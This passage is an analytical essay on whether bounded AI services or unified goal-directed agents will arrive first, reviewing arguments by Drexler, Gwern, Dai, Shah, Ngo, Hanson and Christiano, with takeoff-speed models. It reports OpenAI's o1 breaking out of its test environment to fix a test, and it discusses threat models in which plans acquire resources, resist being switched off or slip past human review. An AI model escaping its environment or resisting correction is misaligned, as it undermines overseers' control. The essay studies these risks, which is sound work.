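The ability to learn new tasks quickly does not clearly imply a unified agent. An accountant can show a general model three examples of an unfamiliar invoice format, and the model will process the next hundred correctly. It has no aim beyond the invoices, and when the session ends it keeps nothing unless the scaffold has saved notes. Drexler therefore treats learning as one more capability that a system can provide.

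However, quick learning removes the safeguard that comes from a system being unable to do other tasks. A translation system from 2017 could not have planned a bank robbery, even if asked. A system that can learn almost any task is limited by its instructions and permissions, which its owner can change in a minute.

### A compact learner against a growing catalogue

A system that can learn new tasks by itself might overtake a catalogue of services while developers are still filling in the gaps. Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes in full. Bostrom considers whether ordinary software could expand task by task until nobody needs general intelligence, and answers that a modern economy contains far too many kinds of work. Even if programmers could write special-purpose software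 for all of them, they would take so long that some of the tasks would change before they finished. Software that could learn new tasks, and find out which ones needed doing, would have a great advantage.

This argument for an agent comes closest to being about the economic threshold. But services do not have to cover every task to transform an economy, since steam engines did so while doing only a few kinds of work.

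The argument is strong against a collection of AI services that programmers extend by hand, but Drexler's collection includes a service that develops new services, so it is also supposed to learn new tasks. Bostrom might answer that such a service has to learn, reason and plan across many subjects, and is therefore a general intelligence. He considers software development the most important task to automate, because a system that can do it can also improve itself. Bostrom and Drexler agree that this ability matters most, but disagree about whether a single agent will have it and use it on itself.

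Yudkowsky has argued for years that a fairly simple general design can beat a large stock of knowledge and specialised parts. Robin Hanson was his main opponent in a long debate about "foom", their word for one AI system very quickly surpassing everyone else. Hanson expected an AI economy to need special-purpose components from many companies and knowledge built up field by field, so no single project could get far ahead.

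In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, and Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned from human games and used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It was superhuman after three days and became the strongest version yet. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky emphasised that DeepMind had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge and got a better player. The design was also much simpler than Hanson's picture of components from a whole economy would suggest. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far beyond any human, without any AI improving itself.

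Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. People still solve most problems with complicated combinations of these tools, and most of the difficulty is in managing that complexity. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool to the set. To show that a single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, Yudkowsky would need a tool so powerful that a few obvious combinations could do nearly everything. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily play itself millions of times. Yudkowsky had already answered this last point by saying that humans had the same advantages and still needed centuries.

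Language models later gave each side some support. Developers use one fairly simple design across an enormous range of subjects, much as Yudkowsky would have expected. But they train it on humanity's accumulated writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero was notable for learning without human games. So far, then, the simple learner has become general only by absorbing existing human knowledge.

Yudkowsky's argument, like Ngo's, concerns a system that overtakes the rest of the world in many fields at once, and it depends on capability rising rapidly. It also supports a general learner coming first more directly than an agent coming first, because his example, AlphaGo Zero, has no goal beyond the current game.

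### Why acting helps a system learn

Someone could build a compact general learner and use it only to answer questions, as Karnofsky proposed with his "tool". Gwern argues that an agent will outperform such a passive tool even at answering questions, because the agent can choose what to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. These choices make it better at learning and prediction as well as at acting.

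As an invented example, suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature between 0 and 100 °C at which an enzyme stops working, to within a tenth of a degree. A passive system gets results from experiments at random temperatures. It needs about a thousand of them before neighbouring temperatures lie roughly a tenth of a degree apart. A system that chooses its own experiments starts at 50 °C. If the enzyme still works there, it tries 75 °C, and each result halves the remaining range. After ten experiments the range is 100/1024, or just under a tenth of a degree. If ε is the acceptable error as a fraction of the whole range, the numbers of experiments are roughly

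passive: 1/ε

active: log₂(1/ε)

The passive system needs ten times as many experiments to make the answer ten times more precise, while the active one needs three or four additional experiments.

Real problems are usually less tidy, and the gains smaller. Gwern mentions adaptive experiments that improve on simple designs by 50% or more. He finds the same principle at nearly every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an image or sentence to focus on, spend longer on hard questions than on easy ones, or look things up in an external memory. A training program can pick the most informative examples and adjust the speed of learning as it goes, and another program can search for a better network design.

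A learning system benefits most from choosing its own actions when success is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip a cup, so a recording of its movements will contain hardly any successes to learn from. An arm that tries its best guess and adjusts after each result will learn to grip the cup. Similarly, AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only when it began to play against itself, because it could then explore positions that no human game contained.

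Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do no worse than a tool. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, which makes it a tool, and it can take actions when they help. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when actions are useless, and enough time for exploration to improve its results. Gwern also admits that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. His claim is about long-run performance, so tools could well arrive first and stay ahead for some time.

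Language models are a difficult case for Gwern's argument. They got most of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text, and he had written that a passive tool "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps". In a later addition to the essay, he points out that GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents very well after only this kind of training. People write text in pursuit of their goals, so a network that learns to continue it also learns something about pursuing goals. Developers now often train models in much the same order as AlphaGo, first to predict what people wrote and then by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked.

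Shah replied that services can get the same benefits without becoming a unified agent. One service can improve how another learns by choosing its data or designing its network. Gwern imagines an example in his own essay, a company that lets customers upload a data set and state what errors cost them. A controlling network would then look for the best design, using what it has learned from thousands of earlier jobs. This is very close to Drexler's service for developing services. Shah still agreed with Gwern overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services wherever possible.

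The agency in Gwern's examples is also limited. A program that decides which photograph to study next acts on its own, but it doesn't plan far ahead. Gwern gives good evidence that the best AI systems will make many choices for themselves, but much less reason to think that all those choices will serve one lasting goal.

### Competition and the person in the loop

Gwern's other reason to expect agents is commercial. If a person has to approve every action, that person soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If human checks take up half of a trading program's decision time, faster software can at most double the program's speed. In chess contests between teams that combined humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. They later selected from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on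 the wrong square.

This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's tool and a smaller one for Drexler's services, which can act without approval as long as the task is bounded. An automatic trading program, for example, can make trades on its own without having any broader goals.

Another of Gwern's examples is more directly about goals. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with a reinforcement learning system that accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. YouTube improved its product by having the software look further ahead, and other companies have the same reason to try it. A longer horizon is still far from an open-ended one, but there is no obvious point at which extending it stops being commercially useful.

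Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now make a similar case in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them, and that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it "more driven" whatever its developers intend. One of their examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model showed unwelcome initiative, but only to complete a short task with a definite end, so the example supports their claim about drive better than it supports a forecast of lasting goals.

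Like the argument from learning, these points concern which kind of system people will prefer once they can have either, not which kind will be available first.

### Copies with the same aims

Gwern's reasoning would allow for millions of separate agents with different owners and purposes. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gave a reason to expect a single agent, or copies of one, to control far more than any company does today. Big companies can spread fixed costs over more customers, but coordination costs grow faster than the number of people, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. Many of these costs come from conflicting interests, as when employers have to monitor employees or people keep useful information to themselves.

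Suppose a company with a monopoly on a certain chip sells it to a robot maker. The chip costs $10 to produce. It is worth $60 to the robot maker in one product and $30 in another, but the robot maker will not reveal these figures, since the chip company would use them to raise its prices. The chip company charges $55, so the robot maker never makes the second product, although each chip in it would have created $20 of value. If copies of one AI ran both companies, they could share the true figures, set an internal price of $10 and make both products.

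Dai's post extends this argument to the whole economy. Considering efficiency alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not run all of it, and thought that some countries might put all their productive resources under a single AI to outcompete the rest. Bostrom had made part of the argument in *Superintelligence*, noting that an AI's modules need not have preferences of their own, so the system would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

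Shah answered that sharing information takes effort even when everyone has the same aims. When he worked in large companies, his interests did not conflict with theirs, but their plans were too big and complicated for him to understand easily. He said copies of one AI could face the same problem. Dai suggested letting each division run almost as a separate company, with a chief executive who looks for occasional gains from coordination. The divisions would then have less to tell each other, and could still trust what they were told. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are a significantly bigger problem than the others. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had remarked that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

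Shah expected services to conflict with one another, because developers would train each one for its own task. Dai concluded that competition would push people from services towards a unified agent. Dai also concluded that an agent able to modify itself would improve faster than a collection of services with the same resources, because its parts would not work against one another while doing the research.

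Services may not have this problem, though. A service trained only to maximise its own score might exaggerate its results to the next service. But it has no shareholders or career to serve, and developers can train services together or build them all from one general model. Dai's version of the argument requires only that copies of an AI be loyal to the same person, not that they have long-term goals of their own. An owner with a large set of loyal, bounded services could therefore get many of the same savings.

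Dai's argument also applies only after somebody has built AGI. Shah pointed out that it doesn't affect the main reason for expecting services first, which is that they seem easier to build.

### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo summarized his case against Drexler as a dilemma about how powerful each service should be. More powerful services are harder to make safe individually, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

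Bostrom warned that software which searches hard enough for a solution may find one that nobody wanted, such as a plan that begins by acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who might interrupt the search. Drexler thinks that intense training for a narrow task makes this less likely in powerful services. In Shah's summary of the argument, a racing car is built for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and neither is a "generally capable vehicle". Training should likewise remove any thinking about strange plans, such as escaping from a computer, because it would hardly ever help with the task. The o1 incident is a small-scale counterexample, since escaping did help. Such plans are likely to help more often as tasks become more varied and difficult.

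If developers keep the individual services weak, something else has to combine them. Ngo imagined an overseer service that could assign any task to the right mixture of other services. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman skill at planning. It would probably also have to work over very long periods to carry out complicated plans and monitor their progress. If it had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services as well, which again raises the question of how well such work can be divided into separate tasks.

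Only the second half of the dilemma bears directly on which comes first, because dangerous services can still arrive early, and a company in a hurry may release them. Services may also have a workable middle range, where they are strong enough to combine but weak enough for people to check. Today's systems, in which a general model directs other models and tools for hours at a time, may be in that range, but nobody has shown how far it extends.

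In his 2023 review, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler granted that advanced services might let dangerous agents arise "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably". The overseer is the most likely place for one to appear, because it would already have the necessary knowledge, planning skill and access to other services. Its owner would only have to give it a goal with no end date.

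## The view that services come first and agents then overtake them

Rohin Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, but he expected a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Structured systems, in which people divide a task into parts and decide how the parts connect, tend to work sooner and with less computing power. Shah thought integrated systems would perform better given enough data, model size and computing power. He was generalising from the recent history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had replaced chains of hand-designed parts with single networks that learned the whole task, and in 2019 the same change seemed to be under way in robotics.

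Shah's claim was only about performance on a given task. He accepted that a modular collection of services would cope better with conditions unlike those in its training, which would make it more robust and easier to adapt. This is an advantage for a company whose customers keep asking for new things, so a service could keep its customers even if an integrated system scored higher on a benchmark.

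### A moving frontier

About two years later, Shah restated his view in a way that says more about timing. For each task, there is some level of data, model size and computing power above which an integrated system does better, at least on cases like those in its training. Below that level, a structured system usually does better. Harder tasks have higher crossover levels. If we treat the three resources as a single quantity *r*, and write *R*(*d*) for the crossover level of a task of difficulty *d*, then

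integrated system ahead: *r* > *R*(*d*)

structured system ahead: *r* < *R*(*d*)

For example, suppose the crossover comes at 10 units of resources for translating a sentence and at 1,000 units for translating a novel. A developer with 100 units should use a single network for sentences and a chain of programs for novels. With 10,000 units, a single network is better for both, and the chain is useful only for something harder. Shah expected that, at any time, structured systems would do the most complex tasks AI could manage, and that integrated systems would later take over those tasks while people found harder ones for structured systems.

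Machine translation has already gone through several rounds of this. Early systems relied on dictionaries and handwritten grammar rules, with separate steps for analysing a sentence and producing its translation. Researchers then added statistics from large collections of text. By 2019, as Drexler noted, the symbolic methods had fallen short of their promise and neural networks had taken the lead. The networks learned their own representations of meaning but often struggled with syntax and logical implication. They still relied on beam search, an older technique that builds a sentence word by word and keeps only the most promising partial versions. Language models later made translation one of many tasks a single network can do.

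Meanwhile, developers could attempt harder translation jobs. The translator of a novel has to keep names, tone and running jokes consistent across hundreds of pages. If a model can read only a few pages at a time, a developer might write one program to split up the book, another to maintain a glossary and a third to compare chapters. A model that can read the whole book needs much less of this help.

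The history of translation fits Shah's frontier well, but it doesn't show agents overtaking services, because translation systems became more integrated without acquiring any goal beyond the text. After exchanging emails with Drexler, Shah distinguished whether AI systems would be opaque and well integrated from whether such systems would pursue long-term goals. He and Drexler clearly disagreed about integration. He was less sure they disagreed about goals, because he thought even integrated systems might well specialise in bounded tasks. He still worried about "inner optimizers", networks that come out of training with a goal of their own. The frontier therefore implies that integrated systems will overtake modular ones, but a forecast that agents will overtake services needs a further argument about goals.

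Services could also become integrated without any rival displacing them. In a discussion with Shah, another commenter imagined a language service that supports a translator, a spelling corrector and several text classifiers. Each could send its errors back to the language service, which would adjust its internal representation to suit them all. Developers would then be training part of the collection end to end, even though customers still saw separate services. Shah broadly agreed and said he rarely meant to imply a strict dichotomy. He mainly worried that people would find the shared representation harder and harder to interpret.

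*Position* (2026) disputes the second half of Shah's forecast and argues that systems of coordinated agents are a better route to AGI than a single ever-larger model. It compares the single model with simple routing, which sends each request to a suitable model, and with more general networks in which agents pass work forward to one another. Part of its evidence is that no single model leads on every benchmark, despite years of scaling. But the models that lead on different benchmarks can all be large integrated systems, and a router that chose among them would add little structure. The paper also connects its argument to "mixture of experts" designs, but these divide the work inside one network, as in Drexler's translation example from 2017, so they don't clearly favour separate agents.

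If Shah's frontier holds, a structured system should be the first to fully automate AI research, because that would be among the hardest tasks AI had ever done. But Shah expected the pattern to last only until human-level AI and a little beyond, "and after that who knows what happens". A simple and very general learning algorithm could also break the pattern earlier by letting developers skip the structured stage. Whoever built an agent would then find many profitable uses that services had not already taken.

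### Ngo's split verdict

Ngo expected the first strongly superhuman system to be an agent, but he thought services would probably change society before then. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, he was "broadly sympathetic" to the idea that services could replace humans at most cognitively difficult jobs significantly before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He suggested that deep learning might keep succeeding at tasks with plenty of training data, even if it never learned to reason in general ways. A system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. If this happened in most professions, society would change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way Bostrom feared.

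The two predictions use different thresholds, and Ngo acknowledged that the second might be wrong. Even if a collection of services became superintelligent first, he expected agents to overtake it because they would have a more efficient internal structure and work harder at improving themselves.

The first half of this verdict looks less certain than it did in 2019. Language models trained on the sort of data Ngo had in mind acquired much more general reasoning than his lawyer example allows for. General reasoning might therefore arrive before services have replaced most lawyers, and the gap between his two thresholds could be short.

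Ngo concluded, with less confidence, that technical safety researchers should concentrate on agents even if services come first. He thought agents were much more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that a large risk is easier to reduce by a given number of percentage points. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. This reasoning treats the two risks as separate, but if people can use safe services to defend themselves against agents, work on services also reduces the risk from agents.

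### Time to prepare

In section 32 of the 2019 report, Drexler argues that a world with superintelligent services could protect itself well enough to coexist with superintelligent agents that do not share its values. AI systems would first compete to design attacks and defences. The people running these exercises would bias the simulated physics in favour of the attackers, to leave a wide margin of safety, and then work out how much larger the defenders' resources had to be. They would deploy the winning defences before any dangerous agent appeared. Surveillance would then set an upper limit on what any untrusted actor could physically do, and security services would block threats early.

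This depends on an agent's strength relative to the rest of civilisation, and doesn't require anyone to build an agent with the right values. Drexler develops the point from Bostrom's idea of "superpowers". An agent has a superpower, such as hacking or strategic planning, only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An agent that appeared in a well-prepared world could therefore be superintelligent and have no superpowers.

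Drexler calls this preparation "unopposed", but there would be little time for it if Wei Dai was right that someone could quickly join services into an agent. Drexler's claim that agents offer no compelling value did not reassure Dai, because an agent might let its owner take over the world before the defences were ready, which would give some people a compelling reason to build one quickly.

Shah guessed that Drexler would deny that an agent could be so much more capable than the collection of services. Dai answered that Drexler then wouldn't need special defences against agents. He could explain how police forces and armies would deal with people who misused services, since the same measures would work against agents. One could reply for Drexler that an agent might be no more useful to its owner than services are, but harder to control. Sensible people would then have little reason to build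 one, and everyone else would still need protection in case someone did. This reply is coherent, but a single reckless group could end the period of preparation by building an agent.

Dai also pointed out that services will arrive at different times. Many services that reduce risk seem to require general reasoning, while many that increase risk can be narrow problem solvers. For instance, a program that finds flaws in software might come years before one that can judge how a new technology will disrupt a society. So even if the first agent came long after the first powerful services, people could spend most of that time waiting for the services they need to reduce risk. Dai thought the order was so hard to predict that any forecast about the safety of services should have very wide error bars.

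Drexler accepts that steeply accelerating progress, driven by private tools, could open a wide gap between the leading group and the rest. A group with a long lead would have the most time to build defences, but also the best opportunity to build an agent and use it against everyone else.

### A plan maker and a plan executor

Dai looked through Drexler's report for a reason to expect agents to arrive later than services. The best he found was a remark that agents, unlike services, require "conceptual breakthroughs". Shah suggested that the missing breakthrough might be long-term planning, and doubted that joining several short-term systems together would supply it. He described one plausible way to get a system that planned much further ahead, which was to run powerful reinforcement learning in a very complex environment where only long-term planners succeed.

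Shah imagined a "plan maker" and a "plan executor" to show what he thought an assembly of services would lack. The plan maker works for an hour and returns a plan. The plan executor carries out the next step of a plan already in progress. Both are bounded, so both could be services, and together they could do any long task. But Shah asked, "Where did the long term optimization come from?" He said the pair would not develop the subgoals that make Bostrom's agent dangerous, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off.

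Dai replied that it would come from the plan maker, which could be one of Drexler's strategic planners. The one-hour limit applies to how long the planner runs, not to how far ahead it plans. Suppose a shipping company asks for a way to win half the freight on a route within ten years. The plan maker returns 400 steps and stops. The executor leases a warehouse and stops, then starts again and hires a crew. If step 212 is to ensure the port authority can't cancel the project, the company has AI that resists interference, even though neither program runs for more than an hour or pursues any goal after it stops.

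Services might be safe if developers designed them to be corrigible, meaning that people could correct them or switch them off. Dai said that their corrigibility would then matter much more than the fact that they were services. People could also read a planner's plans and reject them. But someone who wanted an agent as quickly as possible could remove whatever made the plans suitable for human readers and train the planner to write for machines instead.

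Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". The dangerous subgoals could exist after all, but they would be "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that produced it. In the assembly, long-term optimisation could also happen in the plan, whereas in the usual picture of an agent it has to happen inside the trained system itself, which nobody knew how to achieve.

He still thought the difference mattered for safety, because people could redirect the planner and inspect its plans, and developers could check each plan against a model of what people approve of. Shah thought that if such checks were easy enough, they would become standard practice, and that nobody would gain much by skipping them. This is plausible for the shipping company, which would lose almost nothing by spending a day on a ten-year plan, but less so for an army that has to respond to a cyberattack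 within seconds.

Reading the plan also becomes less useful as plans become more powerful. In a 2021 debate with Shah, Yudkowsky argued that if a plan was powerful enough to save the world, having humans carry it out would not be much safer. His example was instructions for building tiny machines atom by atom, which would be far too long for any person to check. Shah answered that a plan can cause a catastrophe in this way only if it is complicated enough to mislead the people who carry it out. Inspection would therefore work up to some level of intelligence, and he thought that might be enough. If so, there is a range of ability in which an assembly of services is useful and its plans are still readable. That range would give people time to prepare only if AI took a while to pass through it.

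The evidence so far favors Dai's view that an assembly needs no conceptual breakthrough. Developers have since used scaffolds to build many systems of roughly this kind without a new theory of long-term planning. However, most of these systems work on tasks with a definite end, so they are better evidence of how quickly people will join the parts than of whether the result can pursue a goal for years.

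### The service that directs the others

Ngo suspected that the overseer service in his dilemma, which directs all the others, might itself be the agent, partly because of how developers would have to train it. Reinforcement learning usually trains a system in episodes, and the system starts afresh after each one. If a translation service has episodes that last one document, training doesn't reward it for anything that happens later. An overseer that has to see long plans through would probably need arbitrarily long episodes, so it would lack the time limit that bounds the other services.

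A company could also end up with such a service without deciding to build an agent. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo imagines a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI and has another carry it out. Once the executive can't improve on the advice or the execution, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It merges the services into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, and might well give that system an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models.

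Drexler nonetheless argues that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Fast tactical decisions may have to be automatic, but a board that meets four times a year can set the strategy without slowing anything down. This answers the worry about speed better than it answers Ngo's argument that the chief executive would be unnecessary. The company might still keep the executive, though, because it wants someone to be accountable for its decisions.

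Some collections of services might not need a director. Tomašev and colleagues compare one possible network of AI agents to a financial market, where prices combine many traders' decisions and the market can do things that no participant can. An economy of AI services could coordinate itself this way. But each firm in a market still has to plan its own projects, so there could be thousands of directing services with different owners. Some of these might become agents, which would have to compete with one another and with the remaining services.

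In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo later described another possibility, in which no fixed component directs the others. He argued that even if developers trained only one AGI, they would have strong incentives to make many copies and let them share what they learned. Each copy would be generally intelligent and could take on different roles, so any of them could direct the others. Unlike services, each might have large-scale goals of its own. Ngo thought such a group would probably be less goal-directed than a single, equally intelligent AGI, because its members might have different goals. He added that competition between them could still lead the group to behave dangerously.

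## How takeoff speed affects the order

If agents do overtake services, services might have decades to spread first, or only weeks. People usually argue about this in terms of "fast" and "slow" takeoff, but they use those words to mean several different things.

### Speed, jumps and timing

A takeoff can be fast without any sudden jump in ability, and a jump favours an agent most if it comes before services have spread. Some definitions of takeoff speed measure the economy instead of AI's abilities. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, is the best-known defender of a slow takeoff. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he suggests defining a slow takeoff as one where the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The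 world economy now grows by about 3% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in its history.

People who expect a slow takeoff expect more to happen early. Christiano made this point under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress" in an essay he later debated with Yudkowsky. He thought the two sides disagreed mostly about the years before superintelligent AI, not about what would happen after someone built it. On the slow view, weaker AI will have transformed the world before superintelligent AI arrives, while on the fast view the world will look much as it did before, except that one group is about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

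A slow takeoff can also take only a few years. The essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that assumes no jumps. In the model, early AIs speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and near-human ones do most of the work, so each stage takes less time than one would naively expect. In Davidson's tentative median case, an AI that can do every task takes about 3,000 times as much effective computing power to train as one that can do a fifth of tasks. Developers multiply this power by about 20 each year, so they cross the gap in roughly three years.

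### Why gradual progress favours services

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any incredibly intelligent AI first. That version would still transform the world, because it would bring almost as much economic growth and military capability. For example, before anyone has AI that can double the economy in a year, someone should have AI that can grow it by half in a year.

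Suppose a company hopes to build an AI that can run a hospital. Years before that is possible, it can sell one that writes discharge letters, then one that schedules operating theatres, then one that orders supplies. Revenue from each product funds work on the next, and hospitals learn to connect them. By the time anyone can build an agent to run the whole hospital, these services already do much of the work, and the agent has to outperform all of them combined.

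However, Christiano compares stronger and weaker AI, and his argument doesn't imply that the weaker AI will consist of services. It could also be an agent. For example, an agent that can run a hospital for a week might come before one that can run it for years. Gradual progress favours services mainly because customers are unlikely to trust an unreliable system with a long, open-ended job. They will give it short jobs and check the results, so developers will sell early systems as services even if the underlying technology could support an agent.

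Services are less likely to come first if progress depends on one decisive insight. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a world in which a single idea turns AIs from "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence". The group that found this idea would go from a system with little commercial value to one that can do nearly everything, before a market in partial products had time to form. The group could still divide the new system into services, but it would have no existing services to compete with and could build an agent straight away.

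The usual evidence for such an insight comes from evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, yet only humans built a civilisation, and the change took little time by evolutionary standards. Perhaps intelligence depends on some unknown ingredient, and a system without it can achieve little. Christiano gave this argument some weight but replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so that skill could rise quickly once it began to matter. AI developers look for useful abilities all the time, so they are less likely to miss a large improvement.

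Many researchers seem to have found this convincing. In 2019, a large part of the AI safety community still expected some form of discontinuity or fast takeoff. But Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, published that year, reports that the proportion had apparently fallen a lot in a few years, largely because of writing by Christiano and Katja Grace.

### Lumpy innovations and lumpy tasks

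Robin Hanson calls innovation "lumpy" when a few big discoveries bring most of the progress. He based his side of the "foom" debate on the claim that innovation is rarely very lumpy. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), he noted that Drexler was making a similar argument about tasks. A task is lumpy if splitting it between several systems would be much less efficient than giving it all to one.

Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovation can occur separately. If only tasks are lumpy, each year's best system will be a little broader than the last, and a unified agent will reach transformative capability first without a visible jump. If only innovation is lumpy, a big discovery might improve thousands of separate services at once. Christiano's argument is about innovation, so it cannot rule out the gradual arrival of a unified agent. Ngo's example of the essay he could not divide among services is about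 tasks.

Hanson thought economists knew a lot about task lumps, because they study why firms make some things and buy others. A firm does better to make a part itself if the part has to fit closely with the firm's main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to dominate each industry and these monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large. Hanson suspected that people who expect one big AI are repeating this mistake, and that they also underestimate, as beginners do, how much structure a large program needs.

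The comparison with firms is useful but may understate how large an AI system can grow. Conflict between the people in a firm is part of what limits its growth, and Dai's argument about copies with the same aims suggests that AI could avoid much of this conflict. Hanson's case against lumpy innovation does not have this problem. Hanson also said, in an interview reported by Bergal (2019), that human-level AI was a century or more away. That estimate now looks far too long, but the error doesn't count against his view of innovation, because many small improvements can also arrive quickly.

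### A numerical illustration

A simple model shows how these considerations interact. The numbers are invented. Services start at a capability level of 1 and double every 12 months. The best unified agent starts at only 1/8 but doubles every 6 months. After *t* months their levels are

services: 2^(*t*/12)

agent: (1/8) × 2^(*t*/6)

The agent catches up with services in month 36, when both are at level 8. Services are first if the threshold for transformative capability is below that level, and the agent is first if it is above. For example, services reach level 4 in month 24 and the agent in month 30, but the agent reaches level 16 in month 42 and services in month 48.

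| Case | Threshold | Services arrive | Agent arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, low threshold | 4 | month 24 | month 30 |
| Basic model, high threshold | 16 | month 48 | month 42 |
| Agent jumps eightfold in month 12 | 4 | month 24 | month 12 |
| Agent jumps eightfold in month 26 | 4 | month 24 | month 26 |
| Both improve twice as fast throughout | 4 | month 12 | month 15 |
| Agent improves twice as fast from month 12 | 4 | month 24 | month 21 |
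| Services improve twice as fast from month 12 | 16 | month 30 | month 42 |

Which comes first depends on whether a jump in the agent's capability happens before or after services are in place. An eightfold jump in month 12 takes the agent from level 0.5 to level 4, while services are only at level 2. If the same jump happens in month 26, services have already transformed the world, but only two months earlier. The agent then goes from about 2.5 to about 20, far above the services' 4.5.

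In this model, any jump larger than a doubling before month 24 would put the agent first at the low threshold. Dai suggests that someone could quickly combine existing services into an agent, which would have a similar effect. If somebody did this in month 12, the agent would start from the services' level of 2. If it then kept its own faster growth rate, it would reach level 4 in month 18, six months before the services did.

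If both improve twice as fast, the services still come first, but their lead shrinks from six months to three. Speed alone therefore does not determine which comes first. The order can change with a jump in capability, a higher threshold, or feedback that helps one kind of system more than the other. In the last two rows of the table, AI begins to speed up AI research in month 12, and whichever system benefits comes first.

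Ngo forecasts that services will transform the economy but that the first strongly superhuman system will be an agent. Both forecasts also fit the model if the threshold for transforming the economy is low, the threshold for superhuman ability is high, and agents improve faster than services. The model's main simplification is that it treats services and agents as separate technologies. If developers build both from the same general models, most improvements will raise both curves.

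### A fast takeoff without a unified agent

A takeoff could be very fast without one AI rewriting itself, since Drexler's recursive technology improvement could also be very fast. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Drexler expects self-modifying agents to emerge in a world that already has "general superintelligent-level capabilities". He can therefore accept a very fast takeoff and still expect services to come first.

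*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives figures for such a takeoff. It measures AI's total research effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. The computing power available to run AI grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the amount of work each unit of computing power supports, at a given level of ability, grows by a factor of about ten. AI's total research effort therefore grows by a factor of about 25 a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

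Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort will grow much faster than it ever has. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that if this total roughly doubled every year for a decade, the world would make a century's worth of technological progress in that decade. Even in their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it matches human effort. Slow experiments, drug trials and equipment shortages would hold some fields back, but MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in ten years is more likely than not.

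These calculations would be the same whether the AI researchers were copies of one agent or thousands of separate services. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect specialised systems to do some of the work, and mention AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. But their argument relies mainly on general AI researchers that can replace people, so it shows that a service-led takeoff is possible without showing that it is likely.

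Progress could be faster still if AI keeps improving its own software. As a simple illustration, suppose that the amount of research AI does is proportional to the quality of its software, on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose also that every doubling of the total research done so far brings *r* doublings in software quality. Each doubling in quality then takes this fraction of the time the previous one took:

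2^(1/*r* − 1)

If the return, *r*, is 1, every doubling of software efficiency takes equally long. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so if the first took 12 months, software efficiency would reach its physical limits within about 41 months. If *r* is 1/2, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and the acceleration fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that estimates from several areas of software generally put *r* above 1, and that there is a roughly even chance of a feedback loop that makes progress accelerate.

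Services and agents could have different values of *r*. Dai's claim that an agent's parts would not work against one another implies a higher *r* for the agent. Services might have the higher *r* if their parts are easier to test and replace separately. Neither side has measured the difference, which could affect the order more than takeoff speed does.

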